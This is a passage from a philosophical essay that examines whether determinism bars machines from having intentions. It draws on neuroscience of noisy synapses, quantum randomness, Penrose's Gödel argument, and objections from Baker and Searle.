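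The adapted example still doesn't refute premise 3. Cosser's device waits for a sign that Gunnar is wavering, so the example leaves open that Gunnar might have wavered in exactly the same situation. The example does show that someone can have an intention even if they couldn't have ended up without it. A defender of the premise can reply that intending requires the possibility of that first sign of wavering, but would then have to explain why something so slight is essential.

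Steward's argument comes closest to covering intending itself. She holds that beliefs, desires and intentions need a subject who acts on them, so without agents there would be nobody to have them. But the link between agency and intending is indirect. If a traveller decides on Tuesday to catch Friday's train, then all through Wednesday she intends to catch it, whatever she settles about how her limbs move that day. Getting from Steward's conclusion to premise 3 requires the further claim that only a being with a two-way power over its body can be committed to anything. Bratman explains commitment by how a plan guides later choices, without appealing to two-way powers.

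### What philosophers and other people say

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In PhilPapers' comparison over time, the share who accepted or leaned towards compatibilism rose from 59% in 2009 to 63% in 2020. The share for libertarianism, the view that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false, fell from 14% to 13%, and the share for the view that there is no free will fell from 12% to 10%.

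The question was about free will, but someone who thinks people can choose freely in a deterministic world presumably thinks they can intend things there too, so most compatibilists should reject premise 3. Many of the others could also reject it, since they can deny that anyone is free without denying that anyone has plans. The majority may be wrong, but premise 3 can't be taken for granted.

Because Steward appeals to our ordinary concept, other people's judgements are also relevant. *Can AI systems have free will?* cites Carstensen and others (2025) for the claim that people ordinarily tend to think of a free choice as a fork in the road, where the agent could take either path. This supports the idea that choosing involves alternatives, but it doesn't show whether those alternatives must exist with every detail of the past held fixed.

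People's answers about determinism are hard to interpret. In a comment on the Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Sam Murray reported that he and his colleagues had found participants giving inconsistent answers. The blog also describes studies in which participants read about a deterministic universe and decided that nothing close to normal human agency could exist there. They even said that people's actions in that universe did not depend on their beliefs and values.

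Determinism doesn't imply that beliefs and values have no effect, any more than it stops the robot's stored goal from guiding it. People who think determinism bypasses the mind have reason to think it excludes intention, but their judgement doesn't support premise 3 because they are judging a different thesis. This mistake can't fully explain why people think determinism rules out freedom, though. *Freedom From What?* (2022) found that, in one group of participants, judgements about whether desires and decisions cause actions did little to explain the link between determinism and judgements of freedom. Lam and Yeung's *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found the results on determinism inconclusive.

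### Would a random element help?

If the trouble with computers is that their next step is fixed, the obvious remedy is to add chance, as in Turing's machines with a random element. Turing illustrated how chance could be useful with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that starts at 51 and works upwards reaches the answer, 81, on its 31st try. A machine that picks numbers at random does not need to remember which ones it has tried, but it takes 149 tries on average, because only one of the 149 numbers is correct. Turing thought random search would do better when there were many good solutions, as he expected in a machine that learns. Chance can be useful, but in this example it only supplies candidates, and a fixed rule recognizes the answer.

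Pineda (2020), in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, thinks that real decisions need more than this. An ordinary computation gives each input at most one output, so he holds that any "decision" a Turing machine makes is predetermined and the choice is an illusion. He proposes another kind of computing, in which an input can be related to several outputs and the machine picks one of them at random. If input $i$ has $\mu_i$ possible outputs and there are $n$ inputs, he measures the machine's indeterminacy as

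$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \mu_i.$$

An ordinary function has one output for each input, so $e = 0$. A machine with four inputs that allow one, one, two and four outputs has $e = (0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75$. Pineda argues that too little indeterminacy makes computing rigid and too much makes it useless, and that a moderate amount may allow decisions some degree of freedom.

He says that a computer that reads truly random numbers from its surroundings is still deterministic, because each number is a hidden input. But the machine he proposes also needs a way to pick its outputs. If it uses a pseudo-random generator, its choices are predetermined, and if it uses physical noise, he could call that noise a hidden input too. It is better to say that noise does make a machine indeterministic, as in the earlier discussion of hardware generators, and then ask whether it makes the machine's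 choices any more its own.

According to an old objection, intending does not require an open future. If a robot turns left because an atom happened to decay, the turn is no more the robot's doing than if its circuits had determined it in advance. The objection applies to people as well. If a traveller who decided to take the noon train could have decided otherwise with all her reasons exactly the same, her decision looks like luck.

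Steward's view provides a partial answer. She thinks the animal's acting settles the matter, and that this acting consists in the whole animal controlling its parts, not in a chance event that then sets the body moving. For her, it is enough that the traveller could have walked to the station a little faster or on the other side of the street. The traveller need not be liable to drop her plans for no reason.

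This removes the worst of the problem, since chance no longer undermines the intention itself, but it doesn't explain what the openness contributes. When the cat crouches behind one bush instead of another, it can crouch because it controls its body, and a deterministic system could have the same control. Indeterminism adds only that the cat might have gone to the other bush even if nothing about it had been different, and that seems to give the cat no further control.

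### Replacing the noise

Dennett used to ask what true randomness could offer that pseudo-randomness could not. Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* (2010) answers that quantum chance breaks the causal chain that would otherwise fix everything in advance. One can test how much this matters for intention by replacing a machine's true randomness with pseudo-randomness.

Suppose a delivery robot breaks ties between routes, and decides how long to wait at doors, with bits from thermal noise. It therefore meets premise 3's requirement. One night an engineer replaces the noise source with a pseudo-random generator $G$, which turns a short secret starting number, $k$, into a long stream of bits. The generator is good enough that, for every test $D$ that anyone could feasibly run,

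$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{noise}) = 1] - \Pr[D(G(k)) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ outputs 1 if it judges the bits to be truly random, and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers rely on several that have resisted every known attack.

It follows that nobody could notice the replacement by watching the robot. Suppose an observer could tell from a year of deliveries which source the robot was using. Then anyone could test a stream of bits by feeding it to a simulated robot and asking the observer which source it came from. That would be a feasible way to distinguish the two sources, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who inspects the robot's plans and records, as long as she doesn't look inside the generator. The robot will keep to its deliveries, look for other routes and turn down conflicting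 orders as reliably as before.

If the robot had intentions on Monday and lost them overnight, then an intention can vanish without any change in what the robot does. If it still has them, premise 3 is false, because the robot is now deterministic. A third possibility is that the robot never had intentions. This is consistent with premise 3, which states only a necessary condition. But anyone who takes this view needs some other reason to deny that the noisy robot had intentions, and that reason will presumably apply to the deterministic robot too.

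The difference is even smaller if the engineer, instead of installing a generator, records thermal noise on Sunday and plays it back on Monday. The bits are now truly random, and the robot goes through the same steps as it would if the same bits had arrived live. But on Monday its future is fixed, because the chance events have already happened. Dennett argued similarly in *Elbow Room* (1984) that a lottery can be fair even if the organizers draw the winning number before they sell the tickets, provided they keep it sealed. It is hard to believe that whether the robot intends to deliver a parcel depends on when the noise occurred.

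The test is a stronger challenge to premise 3 when the subject is a person, because nobody can deny that she had intentions to begin with. Suppose that chance events in the traveller's brain sometimes affect what she does, and that someone replaces them with a generator that matches their probabilities. Steward could reject this case. As Beebee explains Steward's view, the laws of nature don't even fix the *odds* of what an agent will do, so the generator would have no probabilities to match. But Beebee also points out that the idea of settling doesn't require this claim, since an event with fixed odds still leaves the matter open until it happens. Without the claim, that reason for rejecting the case is gone. After the replacement, the traveller would still pack her bag, check the timetable and turn down lunch, and it is hard to say what intention she would have lost.

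## Does the argument beg the question about the brain?

At the start of the last thought experiment, chance events in the traveller's brain could change what she did. Nobody knows whether this is true of real people, but anyone who uses the determinism argument has to say that it is. People have intentions, so if a person always responds the same way in indistinguishable situations, premise 3 is false and the determinism argument fails.

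### What the charge amounts to

Write $I(x)$ for "$x$ has intentions" and $V(x)$ for "$x$ can respond differently in indistinguishable situations". Premise 3 is then

$$\text{for every } x,\; I(x) \Rightarrow V(x).$$

Premise 3 implies that any person who intends something could have responded differently while in exactly the same mental and physical state. The four steps of the argument give no evidence for that, because they describe circuits and software, not brains.

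To reach a conclusion about people from one about brains, a critic must also assume that a person does nothing her brain and body do not do, which is the counterpart of premise 2. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can reject this assumption. But anyone who accepts premise 2 and rejects its counterpart should explain why people differ from programs in this respect.

The four-step argument does not strictly beg the question, though critics tend to say it does. An argument begs the question when it assumes its conclusion among its premises, and here the conclusion is about software, which premise 3 doesn't mention. Premise 3 does have consequences for people, but a premise can have consequences beyond the conclusion without making the argument circular. Someone who argues that whales have hearts because all mammals do must also believe that bats have hearts, and nobody objects, because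 there is plenty of evidence that mammals have hearts. Whether the critics' objection succeeds depends on the evidence for premise 3.

The argument begs the question if a defender supports premise 3 on the grounds that people can decide to respond differently in exactly the same state, whereas machines only repeat themselves. That reason assumes a difference between people and machines, which is what the critic doubts. She can't establish the difference by appealing to experience, because nobody has ever been in exactly the same state twice, and so nobody has observed a person respond differently in one.

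The charge fails against a defender who has an independent reason for premise 3. Steward has one, since she argues from what acting is and accepts that animals and people must then have open futures. Her argument may fail for other reasons, but it isn't circular. A defender could also consistently say that people would have no intentions if brains turned out to be deterministic, though few would want to say so.

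Evidence about brains can't supply the independent reason by itself. If neuroscientists proved that brains are not deterministic, they would rule out one way for premise 3 to be false but would not show that it is true. Every creature we know to have intentions is also mostly water, but it doesn't follow that intending requires water. So a defender has to show both that brains differ from digital circuits in the right way and that the difference matters to intending.

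### How noisy are neurons?

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre called an axon. Where the axon meets another neuron, at a synapse, the spike may release a packet of chemical transmitter that changes the second neuron's voltage, but often it releases nothing. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, give a release probability of about 50% for synapses between certain large neurons in slices of cortex, and an estimate of about 10% for the same type of synapse in a living animal. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* uses a model of synaptic energy consumption to estimate 45% for the visual cortex of adult rats and 31% for that of cats. Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues (2012) note in *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy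 by Variable Ca2+ Influx* that the probability varies widely even among synapses on the same axon.

Many connections have several release sites, which helps less than one might expect. If each of $N$ sites releases transmitter with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

If a connection has ten release sites and each has a 10% chance of releasing transmitter, the chance that none does is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data from the hippocampus and neocortex in which the chance of complete failure was about 0.3 to 0.4, even with as many as ten sites. So roughly one spike in three has no effect on the next neuron, a failure rate no chip designer would accept between two logic gates.

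Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins in the neuron's membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through. Heat makes them open and close irregularly. In a wide fibre, such as the squid's giant axon, so many channels take part that the irregularities average out. Most axons in the human brain are thousands of times thinner. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that in an axon less than about 0.1 micrometres across, single channels opening by accident would set off so many false spikes that the axon would be useless. The thinnest axons known in any species are about that size, which suggests that noise limits how thin axons can evolve to be.

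Neurons can still be very precise. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same electric current into single neurons from rat cortex. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at nearly the same moment each time, but small differences added up, and the time of the last spike had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. When the current fluctuated as it would in a working brain, spike times stayed consistent throughout, and nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than one millisecond. All ten cells could do this. Russo, Stanley and Najafi (2025) report in *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* that reliability also depends on the type of cell.

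That experiment tested only how a neuron turns a current into spikes. Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the cells' main synaptic inputs with drugs, and noted that synapses might be much less reliable. To study neurons and synapses together, Nolte and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved its complete state and restarted it twice from there, changing only the random numbers that decided events such as whether a synapse released transmitter. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs. Most of this difference came from the synapses.

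They then fed in signals that other researchers had recorded from a rat's thalamus, which relays information from the whiskers to the cortex. Some neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run, despite the noise. The connections between neurons helped, because most of these neurons fired much less reliably when the researchers let only the whisker signals through and replaced the rest of the network's activity with a recording. So noise at a synapse need not affect an animal's behaviour, and how much it does probably depends on what the animal is doing.

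### Why variation between trials does not prove indeterminism

Nolte and colleagues also made their model deterministic by fixing the random numbers in advance, then added a single extra spike to one neuron. The voltages in the runs with and without the extra spike still drifted apart, more slowly than they had with noise but eventually about as far. Even a current so weak that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect. A deterministic network can therefore vary about as much as a noisy one, as long as its starting state is slightly different each time.

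A brain starts in a slightly different state each time. Between two showings of the same picture in a laboratory, a person breathes, moves and forms a memory of the first showing. The experimenter, like the onlooker who couldn't see Turing's wheel, has repeated the input but not the internal state.

Statistics gives an exact way to put this. Let $o$ be a response that an experimenter measures, such as the time of a spike, with the same stimulus every time, and let $s$ be the complete state of the brain when the stimulus arrives. The variance of the response has two parts:

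$$\operatorname{Var}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(o \mid s)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[o \mid s]\big).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(o \mid s)]$ is the variation that would remain if the brain started in exactly the same state, and in a deterministic brain it is zero. The other term comes from differences between starting states. Experimenters measure the total, but they can't measure either term directly because they can't put a brain back into an earlier state.

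Controlling the conditions more tightly helps, but it can't remove the problem. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* describes experiments in which single neurons kept to one pattern of spikes over a wide range of input currents, but at certain values a tiny change shifted their spikes a great deal. Near such a value, a difference too small to notice could make a neuron's spikes look random.

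Neuroscientists have good reasons to attribute some of the variation to the random motion of molecules, but "random" in this sense need not mean undetermined. In classical physics, even this motion follows from where the molecules were and how they were moving. Real indeterminism would have to come from quantum mechanics, and physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics is indeterministic. On the textbook view, some events happen by pure chance. In 1952, David Bohm published a version in which particles follow definite paths and nothing happens by chance. Its predictions are the same as the textbook view's, so recordings from neurons can't show which is correct.

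The recordings do show a difference in engineering. A logic gate restores its signal, so heat almost never changes a bit, whereas heat can affect whether a synapse passes on a message at all. Even a complete description of a brain's connections, voltages and spikes could therefore be compatible with different results, because the outcome also depends on molecules that the description leaves out. By the standard that makes a digital circuit deterministic, a brain probably isn't deterministic. This is the defender's best evidence, but a delivery robot with a hardware random number generator that draws on thermal noise isn't deterministic by that standard either. The defender still needs to explain why such noise should matter to having intentions.

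### Mitchell: organisms that use chance

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, set out eight conditions under which a whole organism, rather than just some part of it, causes what it does. One condition is that physics at the smallest scale must not fix what happens next. If it did, they argue, the organism as a whole would have nothing left to contribute. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, which leaves what they call "causal slack". Evolution and learning then shape the organism so that larger patterns influence which possibility comes about.

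Potter and Mitchell illustrate such patterns with a neuron that fires only when its inputs add up to a certain threshold. Many different arrangements of incoming spikes reach the threshold, and the neuron responds to all of them in the same way, so the pattern makes the difference, as with the pigeon and the red patch. Patterns also come to mean something to the organism. A bacterium swims towards a food chemical because its ancestors survived by doing so, and in that sense the chemical means something good to it. They regard indeterminacy as necessary for all this but not sufficient, since many things that involve chance are not agents.

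Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, defends this picture against the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who argues that people have no free will. Mitchell compares making a decision to sentencing a criminal. Nobody could feed a country's laws and past cases into an algorithm and get the right sentence for every future crime, because the relevant facts can combine in endless ways. The judge has to work out how much each fact matters in each case. He thinks people facing a new situation likewise have to adjust the weight they give to their goals and beliefs as they go along, and that because their neurons are noisy, nothing has settled the result beforehand.

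Much of this applies to deterministic machines. An inverter also gives the same output for many slightly different inputs. For each text, a language model's attention heads calculate how much weight to give every earlier token. The model's developers don't set those weights for the particular text, and the calculation can still be deterministic.

Mitchell also writes that thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying neural and physical processes were completely deterministic. Digital chips are a counterexample to the general principle, because they produce repeatable bits from parts in which electrons move partly by chance. Elsewhere in the same reply, he allows that higher-level constraints could force a single outcome on noisy parts, but says there is no evidence of this in the brain. His claim about the brain is more defensible, and the unreliability of synapses gives it some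 support.

Even so, it isn't clear that chance is what gives an organism control in Mitchell's account. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary from October 2025, observes that on Potter and Mitchell's own view, an organism gains control by constraining the chance events inside it. The organization that constrains them makes the behaviour the organism's own, and a deterministic system can be organized too. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, the philosopher Philip Goff summarizes Mitchell's position as two theses: deterministic laws of physics would rule out free will, and indeterministic laws make room for it. Both theses are about the laws of nature, which are the same for brains and chips. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), a paper that Mitchell co-wrote and revised in January 2026, proposes that philosophers start from the indeterministic universe that physics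 describes. That premise also applies equally to brains and computers.

According to the episode description for *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell*, from the podcast Brain Inspired, Mitchell's book *Free Agents* (2023) holds that free will could not have arisen without indeterminacy but doesn't require any for its continuing exercise. On that reading, a person could decide something at a moment when only one outcome was possible, so premise 3 would be false. A defender who wants to use Mitchell's work would have to change the premise to the historical claim that anything with intentions must have come about in a world with chance in it, a condition that a delivery robot meets if its designers do.

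### Penrose: beyond computation

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, argues that brains do something no computer can, but he doesn't think they do it by chance. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of rules $F$ that a computer could follow to prove statements about whole numbers, as long as $F$ is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a statement $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this statement". If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G_F$, and so $G_F$ is true.

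Penrose argues that a mathematician who understands and trusts $F$ can see that $G_F$ is true, although $F$ can't prove it, so she must be doing something other than following $F$. He concludes that mathematical understanding isn't computable, because the same argument applies to any rules proposed to describe her reasoning.

The usual reply is that what the mathematician can see is only

$$F \text{ is consistent} \;\Rightarrow\; G_F,$$

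and $F$ can prove that as well. To get from there to $G_F$, she needs to know that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ were the procedure that really produced her mathematical judgements, it might be far too long and complicated for her to check. Hilary Putnam pressed this point when he reviewed the second book. It might not even be consistent, since mathematicians sometimes make mistakes that they fail to notice.

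Penrose also needs something in the brain that could carry out a non-computable process. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, collapse according to a physical law that nobody has discovered. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that warm surroundings would destroy such states within about a ten-trillionth of a second, much too soon to affect a neuron. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and gave longer estimates, but most physicists and neuroscientists remain unconvinced.

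Even if Penrose is right about all of it, his theory wouldn't support premise 3, because a process can be both non-computable and deterministic. The shop that follows a sealed ledger is deterministic, though no procedure could produce the ledger. Penrose himself described a toy universe whose laws fix every step but which no computer could simulate. If the traveller's brain worked like that, she would choose the same train every time she was in the same state, and premise 3 would imply that she had never intended to catch it. His theory would count against reproducing human understanding on a computer, but it wouldn't support the objection to computers that they are deterministic.

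### Faggin and D'Ariano: quantum states as experience

In "Hard Problem and Free Will" (2022), the microprocessor designer Federico Faggin and the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano propose that a quantum system in a pure state, meaning a state that quantum theory describes as fully as it can, experiences that state from the inside. The experience is private because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In their account, free will operates when the quantum state gives rise to a definite, classical result, which the state itself does not fix. An ordinary computer stores bits that anyone can read and copy, so on this view it has no inner life and makes no free choices.

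Unlike Penrose's theory, this one would give people what premise 3 requires, since the same state could lead to different results. But it assumes that quantum states are experiences, so it doesn't resolve doubts about whether brains are special in this way.

The quantum results also follow a strict rule. If a system is in state $\psi$, the probability of getting result $k$ is

$$p_k = |\langle k \mid \psi \rangle|^2,$$

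the squared size of the overlap between $\psi$ and the state that stands for $k$. Commercial random-number generators work by this rule. Some send single photons at a half-silvered mirror, where each has an even chance of passing through or bouncing off. If an engineer connected one to the delivery robot, the robot's choice between two corridors would depend on a quantum state that nobody could copy and that didn't fix the result. Hardly anyone would say that the robot had thereby gained the ability to intend something.

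Faggin and D'Ariano could answer that the photon isn't part of a single quantum state belonging to the whole robot, whereas a person has such a state. That would be a real difference, but it would require a brain, or a large part of one, to remain a single quantum system at body temperature for long enough to make a decision. There is no good evidence that brains do this, and Tegmark's calculation counts against it.

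### Landgrebe and Smith: too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith base their case on mathematics instead. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they list seven features of complex systems. For example, such systems gain and lose parts, and they draw on energy that keeps them from settling down. They are also chaotic, so small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematical model can predict a system with all seven features well enough. Since such systems exist both around us and in our heads, they conclude that AI programs, which are mathematical models, can neither cope with the world as people do nor reproduce a human brain. According to Philosophy News, they think the same limit applies even to the simplest living things, such as single-celled archaea, in which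 more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, doubts that good enough models are always out of reach. He cites DART, the mission in which NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid, as a case where people found sufficiently accurate approximations because they wanted to. But his main objections are to other steps. He questions whether people really cope with hurricanes and stock-market crashes. If they do, they use rough and often faulty models, which a machine could use too. If rough models aren't enough for coping, then people can't cope either, so the same inability in machines is no objection to them.

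Simon also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same kind. Forecasters may be unable to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, yet a simulation can produce storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, engineers who couldn't duplicate any living person's brain might still build something with human-level intelligence. Copying a particular brain matters more to people who hope to survive by uploading their minds.

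A defender of Landgrebe and Smith might still argue that intelligence requires a fully complex system. But digital systems can be complex too. Simon gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules and produce endlessly varied patterns. He thinks neural networks also show several of the seven features, especially during training, when their weights keep changing. But he agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody yet knows how, or how much, brains use their complexity.

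The Game of Life is completely deterministic, which also shows that this dispute has little to do with premise 3. The deterministic runs of the simulated cortex showed that a system can be chaotic without any randomness. A brain could be too complex for anyone ever to model and still do the same thing whenever it was in the same state.

### "The brain is just a machine too"

Critics of the determinism argument can beg the question themselves. Many people answer the claim that machines can't intend anything by saying that the brain is a machine too. In 2010, David Chalmers used that premise to argue that human-level AI will eventually arrive. According to Philosophy News, Landgrebe and Smith objected that he had overlooked the difference between living and lifeless systems. A living thing produces its own energy-storing molecules, keeps itself alive and reproduces, whereas a lifeless one has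 to get its energy from outside. That difference may not matter to intelligence, but Landgrebe and Smith were right to ask for an argument.

The word "machine" makes the assumption easy to miss. Calling the brain a machine may mean only that it obeys the laws of physics, for which there is excellent evidence. It may also mean that the brain always does the same thing in the same state, or that a digital computer could reproduce what it does. Neither follows from obeying the laws of physics. Radioactive material obeys them, but on the textbook view of quantum mechanics its next decay isn't determined. A critic who says that premise 3 is false *because* brains are deterministic is claiming more than anyone knows, and given how unreliable synapses are, the claim doesn't look likely.

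But a critic needn't claim that much. It is enough to say that nobody has given a good reason to believe premise 3, which requires no opinion about brains. And uncertainty about brains is itself a problem for anyone who is confident of the premise. Write $P$ for premise 3, $I$ for "people have intentions" and $V$ for "people can respond differently in indistinguishable situations". Since $P$ and $I$ together imply $V$, the laws of probability require that

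$$\Pr(P) + \Pr(I) - 1 \;\le\; \Pr(P \text{ and } I) \;\le\; \Pr(V).$$

Suppose someone is 99% sure that people have intentions. After reading about synapses and the disagreements over quantum mechanics, she is 60% sure that people could respond differently in exactly the same state. Then she can be at most $0.60 + 1 - 0.99 = 61\%$ sure of premise 3. If she accepts premises 1 and 2 and has no other reason to deny that software has intentions, she can also be at most 61% sure of the argument's conclusion.

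She could become surer of premise 3 by becoming surer of $V$. Better evidence from physics and neuroscience might justify that, but it would have to show that chance events among molecules affect what people do. Otherwise she would have to infer how the matter in people's heads behaves from what intending is. People were certain that other people intended things for thousands of years before anyone recorded from a neuron, so she would need a very strong argument to show that they had been relying on a fact about physics.

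## Which objections to machine intention do not depend on determinism?

Someone can give up premise 3 and still deny that machines intend anything. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sorted 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems, including ones about analog processing, living bodies, electromagnetic fields and quantum effects. They don't claim the list is complete, but none of the 14 is that digital systems are deterministic.

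People confuse some arguments against machine intention with the determinism argument because both start from how computers work. These other arguments concern where a machine's goals come from, whether its symbols mean anything, what engineers check about its chips, and how its parts affect one another. We can test whether such an argument depends on determinism by asking whether a machine with true randomness would escape it, and whether a deterministic system could meet its requirement. The second question matters more, because even if a machine with true randomness would not escape the argument, an objector could still say that randomness is necessary but not enough.

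### Goals that come from the makers

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in his 1950 paper that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to respond that he, not the machine, deserved the credit for the surprise.

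Turing's better answer was a machine that learns. He proposed writing a program like a child's mind, with few mechanisms and "lots of blank sheets" (quoted in Berkich 2018, *Machine Intentions*), and then educating it. The rules for learning would stay fixed while the rules it learned kept changing. Turing compared this with the United States Constitution, under which legislators pass and repeal ordinary laws. So a machine can acquire ways of working that nobody wrote. But its teachers still decide what counts as success, and an objector can say that the machine's goals are really the teachers' goals.

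The logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord illustrated this objection with a robot called PERI in "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us" (2008). PERI's program made it either hold a globe, which stood for doing something good, or drop it, which stood for doing something bad. The programmers' code determined which it did. Bringsjord thought that adding a random element wouldn't help, because chance would then determine the action and PERI would still not have chosen it. Like Wyard, he wanted the action to come from something other than the program and the surroundings.

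The philosopher John Sullins replied that people are products of their upbringing, so they are no better off than PERI. Nobody chose the genes and childhood that gave them their first desires, and any later attempt to change those desires starts from the ones they already have. Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that for this reason nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, whether or not determinism is true. But he didn't conclude that people have no intentions. A waiter who brings a customer an espresso intends to bring it, even though the customer chose it.

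An objector might answer that designers give a machine its goals for their own purposes, while evolution had no purposes for people. Alfred Mele's 2006 example of a man called Ernie suggests that this difference doesn't matter to intention. In a deterministic universe, a goddess arranges the atoms of a fertilized egg so that Ernie, who will grow from it, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for the action, but he deliberates, decides and acts as anyone else would, so it would be odd to say he didn't mean to do it. Someone who accepts premise 3 will deny that he has intentions, but because his world is deterministic, not because a goddess made him.

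### Does a machine need to think "I"?

Lynne Rudder Baker gave a different reason for denying agency to machines in "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981). Berkich, who answers her step by step, strengthens her wording slightly to match her title. In outline, the argument runs:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires a first-person perspective that nothing third-personal can replace.
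3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

Baker based step 2 on Héctor-Neri Castañeda's account, in which someone who intends to do something is disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No description can replace "I" in that thought. Oedipus does not realize that he is the killer of Laius when he demands that someone find the killer, so he cannot substitute "I" for "the killer of Laius" in his thinking. For step 3, she argued that no amount of third-person information forces a shift to first-person knowledge, and that a machine can only transform such information by rules.

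Suppose a robot has a floor plan that shows five robots as dots, one of which is blocking a fire exit. The plan could give every robot's name and position and still leave out which one is reading it. Engineers solve this by marking one dot as the robot's own position and connecting the program that uses the mark to that robot's wheels. Baker would rightly say that this isn't self-consciousness, but step 2 is true only if forming an intention requires self-consciousness.

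Berkich thinks intention doesn't require self-consciousness. On Davidson's account, an intentional action is caused partly by the person's belief that by doing one thing she will bring about another. Berkich says she can have that belief in two ways. She might think of herself as "I", which requires self-consciousness, or she might have a belief that is in fact about her, which requires only that she represent herself somehow. He imagines a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before he climbed, the tiger might kill him before he got up the tree. Baker's requirement of self-consciousness would therefore exclude many ordinary human intentions.

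Baker later came closer to this view. A dog that wants a bone and remembers where it is buried will dig there, reasoning from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Baker called this a rudimentary first-person perspective and thought it was enough for a minimal kind of agency, which dogs and infants have. She reserved a "robust" perspective for persons. Berkich points out that she never explained how children move from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one, though they do so easily.

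He also attacks step 3. He says Baker's picture of programming fits a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a notched disk. Modern machines gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, and sometimes write programs of their own. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and picked their own routes. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort" but admits that someone would still have to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

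This part of his reply is less convincing. Baker's point was about the kind of information a machine has, and a rover's camera images are third-person information even if no programmer supplied them. His reply about Thog is better, though it works best for quick actions. Planning to catch a train on Friday may require the traveller to represent herself as someone who will still be around then, but that too seems to need only a representation of herself that guides her own actions.

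Adding random bits to a robot wouldn't give it a first-person perspective of either kind. When Baker said that the perspective "is not the result of any rule-governed process", she meant rules that someone could specify in a program, not determinism in general. A brain could be deterministic without following any such rules, and nothing in her argument would rule out its having a first-person perspective.

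### Symbols without meaning

The delivery robot can't intend to take a parcel to room 12 unless something inside it means room 12. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle argued that running a program never gives a machine's symbols any meaning for the machine. He imagined himself shut in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes that are excellent answers, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concluded that the program doesn't make it understand Chinese either.

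According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorized the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some critics reply that this would create a second mind in his brain that did understand Chinese, so his own ignorance of the language would prove nothing about that mind.

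The "robot reply" gives the system cameras and wheels to connect its symbols with things in the world. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. Others suggested a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But he never denied that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought an artificial system could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

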